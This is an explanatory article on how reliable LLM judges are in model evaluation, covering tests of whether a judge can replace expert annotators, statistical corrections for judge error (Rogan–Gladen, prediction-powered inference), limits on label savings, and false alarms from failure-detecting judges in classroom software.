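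For two evenly matched models, a two-point change in win rate corresponds to about 14 Elo points, which is more than Claude Opus 5.5's November lead over Meta's and Moonshot's best models. The six-point bias is hypothetical, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that a judge can also disadvantage its own company's models. But a bias of this size would be enough to change the ranking.

If the three judges and their makers' newest models all make the same mistake, the panel may also reject a correct answer from another company's model that does not make it. Comparing ratings calculated separately for each judge would reveal biases toward particular companies without any human labels, but not errors that all three judges share. Detecting those would require an answer key or experts.

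## Testing whether a judge can replace experts, and correcting its scores

With a few hundred expert labels, researchers can test whether a judge is good enough to replace the experts, and can estimate how far off its scores are in order to correct them. Norman and colleagues' protocol does neither, because it sets only minimum checks for reliability and bias, with no standard for replacing a person.

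### Leaving out one expert at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed such a standard in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people to label 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one person's labels aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the other people's ratings.)
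2. Count the items on which the judge fits the others at least as well as the person does, and those on which the person fits them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share of items, because human labels cost more. If the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains, the judge wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for testing several people at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

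Suppose three experts label 100 answers, and the judge is compared with the first expert on how well each fits the other two. The expert fits better on 20 answers, the judge fits better on 15, and they tie on 65. The judge therefore does at least as well on 80% of the answers, and the expert on 85%. With an allowance of 20 points, the judge's 80% only has to beat 65%, and it does (p is about 0.007). With an allowance of 10 points, it has to beat 75%, and 100 answers are too few to show that it does (p is about 0.2). A judge that fits the panel slightly worse than the expert can therefore still win if the allowance is large enough.

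Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The larger allowance for experts makes economic sense because their time costs the most. But it also makes beating experts easier than it sounds, in the fields where a wrong grade may do the most harm.

They tried six models on ten datasets, two of which contain images that only four of the models could read. The table gives the results with a plain prompt.

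| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
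| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Chat answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 cases, mostly on simple labelling tasks. No model passed on the two tasks closest to what LLM judges usually do, comparing chat answers (MT-Bench) and rating summaries (SummEval). When the prompt included four worked examples, two of the models passed on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset without a pass. All six models are now old, and the strongest of them are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

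A failed test is hard to interpret on small datasets. MT-Bench had about two labels per item, so setting one annotator aside left only one other for comparison. GPT-4o failed even though it did at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on 77% of items, possibly because there were too few labels to demonstrate a win.

The test can also favor a judge whose ratings correlate poorly with the experts', as it did on SummEval. Mistral 7B's correlation was only 0.12, yet by the test's measure it was the best of the six judges, doing at least as well as a random expert on 62% of ratings. GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.54, did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. SummEval's experts mostly gave top marks for fluency, so a judge that gives nearly everything a high mark will usually be close to them. Anyone using the test on skewed ratings should therefore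 check a correlation as well.

### Replacing one label per item

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each label, and each person has to label many of the items. Large projects often spread the work over many people who label a few items each. For these projects, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual labels instead of all of a person's labels. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, swaps one of the three for the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the results show with confidence that alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is one minus the human alpha. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

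In simulations with 200 items and a known right answer for each, this test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. There is also some evidence from a real image dataset that comes with correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person on it, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

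Omar and colleagues then tested 18 mostly recent models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning. That rose to 95 (47%) when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, a generous count because the prompt was picked after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On SummEval, swapping in Gemini's labels raised the experts' alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54. The models have improved since 2024, but a developer still can't assume a strong model will pass on a new task.

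The margin grows as people disagree more, so a useless judge can pass when people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below about 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Several of their own datasets of preferences between AI-generated images, videos or voices fall below 0.2. A pass at that level means only that the judge's labels share as little information with people's labels as another person's would. Because both tests use people's labels as the only standard, neither can detect an error that the judge and the people share.

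### Agreeing with people more than people do

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested more models on a simpler task. Three trained annotators and 54 models were given the correct answers and scored 1,994 responses as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Han and colleagues then calculated each model's average kappa with the individual annotators and compared it with the kappas between annotators. They called a model human-like if it was within one standard deviation of the human average, and super-consistent if it was more than one standard deviation above it. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 of the 54 passed both tests.

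A judge may score above the human average because it is more reliable. People sometimes disagree because one of them has made a careless mistake, and a judge that makes fewer such mistakes will agree with each person more often than people agree with one another. But a judge can also score above the average by always taking the most common view. If one annotator in three notices that an oddly worded answer is correct, a judge that misses this will agree with the other two and score higher than a judge that notices it. Han and colleagues mention both possibilities, greater reliability and oversimplification.

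Which of these applies depends on the task. When people check an answer against a known correct answer, most disagreements are probably mistakes, and a more consistent judge is welcome. When they rate whether a comment is offensive, the disagreement may be what a researcher wants to study. For such cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, in which a judge fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin.

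For these four models, though, the explanation may be noise. Their kappas range from 0.804 to 0.813, while the published human average is 0.801. Differences of about 0.01 are within sampling error for 2,000 answers, and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. Bagel 34B counted as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, even though GPT-4.5 had a slightly higher kappa, 0.806, and counted as human-like. If kappa behaves like a correlation, a judge with no errors would reach about 0.9 with a typical annotator, and none of the models came near that. The four are best described as about as good as one more annotator, on a task that the reference answer makes fairly easy.

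### Working back to the true pass rate

A judge that fails these tests can still be useful if researchers know how it errs. Suppose it passes a certain share of the good outputs (the true-positive rate, TPR) and a certain share of the bad ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). The pass rate it reports is then a mixture of the two:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

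true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Typical judges of feedback on student programs passed 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones. If such a judge passes 90% of all outputs, the true pass rate is (0.90 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or 71%. If it passes 93%, the true rate is 86%. The judge's pass rate can only fall between 75% and 96%, a range of 21 points, so each point of difference in that rate becomes nearly five points in the corrected one.

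Errors in the estimated rates grow in the same way. If the judge passes 80% of bad outputs instead of the estimated 75%, a reported pass rate of 90% means a true rate of 63%, not 71%. If it passes 70% of them, the true rate is 77%. Experts would have to grade about 300 bad outputs to estimate the false-positive rate to within five points, and bad outputs are scarce when models are good.

Even a lenient judge's raw score can be too low when models approach saturation. This judge also fails 4% of good outputs, so it scores any model with a true pass rate above 95% too low.

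Comparing models adds another problem, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias the comparison, particularly when the true- and false-positive rates are close together. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the outputs from each of two models, but passes 75% of the first model's bad outputs and 80% of the second's, perhaps because the second makes mistakes the judge would also make. The true shares of good outputs are 71% and 63%, but a researcher who applied the 75% to both models would conclude that they were equally good.

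### Combining a few expert labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with the Rogan–Gladen correction as the other main approach to the problem. The judge grades everything, experts grade a small random sample, and the average difference between them on that sample serves as the correction:

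estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

If a judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs, and on a random 200 of them it passes 181 while the experts pass 145, the difference is −36 out of 200, or −18 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 90% gives an estimate of 72% for the share of all 10,000 outputs that experts would pass. The correction works whether the judge is lenient or strict, and whatever the reason, because the sample measures the net effect directly.

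A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the experts' labels alone would be. Researchers therefore give the judge a weight between zero and one, depending on how closely its verdicts track the experts':

estimate = experts' average on the sample + weight × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

In this form, the judge's scores only show whether the outputs the experts graded were better or worse than usual. Here the judge passed 90.5% of the sample and 90% of all outputs, so the sample was very slightly better than average, and the experts' 72.5% should come down by at most half a point. With the best weight, and enough data to estimate it, adding the judge's scores never makes the result less precise.

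The table compares the methods when the true pass rate is 71%, experts grade 200 randomly chosen outputs, and the judge grades an unlimited number. The second judge is as accurate as the one that graded professional work in the MKA study, where each criterion stated the expected value. The figures follow from the standard variance formulas.

| 95% margin of error, in points | Judge passes 96% of good, 75% of bad | Judge passes 98% of good, 7% of bad |
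|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | ±6.3 | ±6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±19 | ±2.8 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±5.9 | ±2.6 |

With the lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is three times less precise than averaging the 200 expert labels alone. Prediction-powered inference barely improves on that average. With the accurate judge, both methods cut the margin of error by more than half.

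The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the experts labeled outputs from a different source, such as last year's model. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when the share of good outputs has changed, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same. A better model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so the old false-positive rate may well be too low, which makes fresh labels the safer option.

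### When the error rates have only bounds

A team with 50 expert-labeled outputs may have only ten or twenty bad ones, so its estimate of the judge's false-positive rate will be very rough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The method treats the true pass rate and the judge's two error rates as unknowns, and finds the values that make all the data most probable, including both the outputs that experts graded and the far larger number that only the judge graded. Its new feature is a requirement that the two error rates stay within bounds.

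The bounds come from the expert labels. If the judge passed 15 of 20 outputs that experts failed, the method allows a false-positive rate of about 62% to 83%, and the range narrows as labels accumulate. The bounds rule out implausible error rates for the judge, even if those rates fit the data slightly better. They also introduce some bias. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so a true rate will lie outside its bounds about one time in four, which will pull the estimate in the wrong direction. They accept this bias because the bounds make the estimates vary less.

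The method reduced the average squared error modestly, by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that sorts outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced squared error by up to 30%, which makes a typical error about 16% smaller. Both helped most when labels were scarce.

### Why a judge saves at most half the expert labels

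An uncorrected judge is most dangerous when it evaluates the newest models, which are the ones people most want to evaluate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they match its answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets those 80 right plus 15 more. Model B is better, but it scores only 85 because the judge marks it wrong on the 15 questions where it corrects the judge's errors. Model A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes.

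A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with experts on 85% of outputs, its errors could, in the worst case, raise the weaker model's score by 15 points and lower the stronger model's by 15, so only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Real judges are rarely that bad, but for models two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% to give the same guarantee.

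Correction removes the bias, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many expert labels it can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correction can cut the number of expert labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. The proof assumes pass-or-fail scores, a random sample graded by experts, and a correction method that gives unbiased estimates. A slightly weaker version covers judges that score on a continuous scale.

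The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that the best possible saving depends only on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With unlimited judge verdicts, each expert label is worth

1 / (1 − correlation²)

labels without a judge. A squared correlation of one half makes each label worth two. They then show that a judge which is no more accurate than the model can't exceed one half.

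An example with yes-or-no questions shows why. Suppose the new model answers 90 of 100 correctly and the judge is no more accurate, so at least ten of the judge's verdicts are wrong. Researchers need the judge to help find the model's ten mistakes. In the most useful case, it flags all ten but also flags ten correct answers, so half of its flags are right. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8. In general, the maximum for yes-or-no questions is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches two as the model approaches perfection. The saving is smaller if the judge misses any of the model's mistakes.

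In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two. They found larger savings only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This helps a company checking a small, cheap model, but not anyone testing the best model available.

Giving the judge a reference answer is another way around the theorem's limit, because the theorem depends on how accurately the judge grades, not on whether it could have done the work itself. By the same formula, the accurate judge in the table above makes each expert label worth about six. An expert has to write the references or criteria only once, and they can be reused for every new model, whereas expert labels cover only the outputs the experts read.

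References don't always help that much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the olympiad proofs with reference solutions, but its error rates imply that each expert label would be worth only about two. The advantage also shrinks as models improve and the benchmark saturates. If the true pass rate rose from 71% to 98%, the accurate judge would make each label worth about 1.75 instead of six, because the judge would then make about as many errors as the model.

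Researchers also have to keep collecting expert labels, though a good judge lets them do so less often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings that combine human votes with a judge's predictions as the votes come in. It proves that if the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks towards zero, the estimate of which model they prefer no longer improves at the usual rate as data accumulate. This holds even if the judge never changes, as long as people's preferences are noisy.

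### Re-ranking models on saturated benchmarks

Some researchers hope that judges can also get more information from old benchmarks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEAL* that two models can both solve a problem but write solutions of different quality. They took four saturated benchmarks, covering programming, school mathematics, general knowledge and software tool use, and chose eight models with nearly equal scores on each.

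For every task, a judge first makes a rough ranking of the eight answers, which determines how they are paired in a knockout tournament. It then compares the answers in each match using fixed principles and a checklist. After each round, another call to a model makes the checklist more specific, so that the judge examines the remaining answers more closely. In one programming problem, a function had to check whether three numbers were integers. The checklist began with a vague item about details that the tests don't cover, and ended with specific ones, such as whether the function rejects 3.0.

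The tournament took about 12 calls per task, compared with 28 for judging every pair, and cost $59 instead of $174 on the programming benchmark. Its rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every pair, and both methods put the same model first on all four benchmarks. However, a simpler method that scored each answer separately reached 0.81 to 0.95 for $17. With only eight models in each ranking, the differences in correlation between the tournament and separate scoring are small.

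The more serious limitation is that the standard of comparison was an LLM judge. The results show that the tournament can substitute for a larger number of comparisons by a judge, not that experts would rank the models in the same order. Chen and colleagues note that spreading the scores out doesn't make the ranking valid. On the mathematics benchmark, the ranking from judging every pair had a correlation of −0.57 with the original scores. Those scores were almost tied, so the correlation may mean little, but it raises the question of what the judge was rewarding once nearly all the answers were right. It may have been rewarding clearer explanations, which have some value but don't measure mathematical ability.

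For code, the extra information is more plausible, since a function that wrongly accepts 3.0 has a real fault that the tests missed. Experienced programmers could rank the answers to 50 or 100 of the tasks, and the alternative annotator test would show whether the judge can replace the programmers.

### False alarms in classroom software

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools used by millions of teachers, uses LLM judges to find rare failures in conversations, such as a chatbot ignoring a student's distress, rather than to rank models. The judges pass these failures to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed those analysts. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model disagreed with 94% of the flags. A supplier's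 upgrade to the judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although nothing was wrong with the product.

These judges were too strict, unlike the lenient ones above, but the main difficulty is that real failures are rare. If one output in a thousand is bad, and a judge catches every bad output but also flags 1% of the good ones, about ten of every eleven flags will be false.

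Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. Most judges now run up to five times on the same output and flag it only if every run fails it. They also chose the model separately for each judge, and rewrote most of the rubrics so that a failure has to be unambiguous or affect the response as a whole. For example, the flattery rubric used to fail a response with three phrases of excessive praise, but now requires at least five, and they must visibly displace the teaching.

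| On 2,482 test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The unanimous verdicts probably explain only part of the improvement. When the team kept three rubrics unchanged and increased the runs from one to three, flags fell by about 40%. Most false alarms therefore remained after repeated runs, as expected if a judge repeats its own mistakes. Five of the 21 judges still run only once, including the one for reading level, whose flags fell from 11.3% of cases to none. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the new rubrics the main cause.

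The direction of the result is more certain than the exact figures. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier ones, so the first audit may have missed some real failures. The team also refined the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them.

It is also unclear what the judges now miss. They caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures, but the team had written those cases to be unmistakable and kept only the ones that several LLM judges had also recognised. If one run in five passes a subtler failure, that failure no longer reaches the main queue, though the system records the split verdict. To estimate how many failures the judges miss, people would have to read a random sample of passed outputs. If they read 3,000 and found no failures, the true failure rate among passed outputs could still be as high as one in a thousand.
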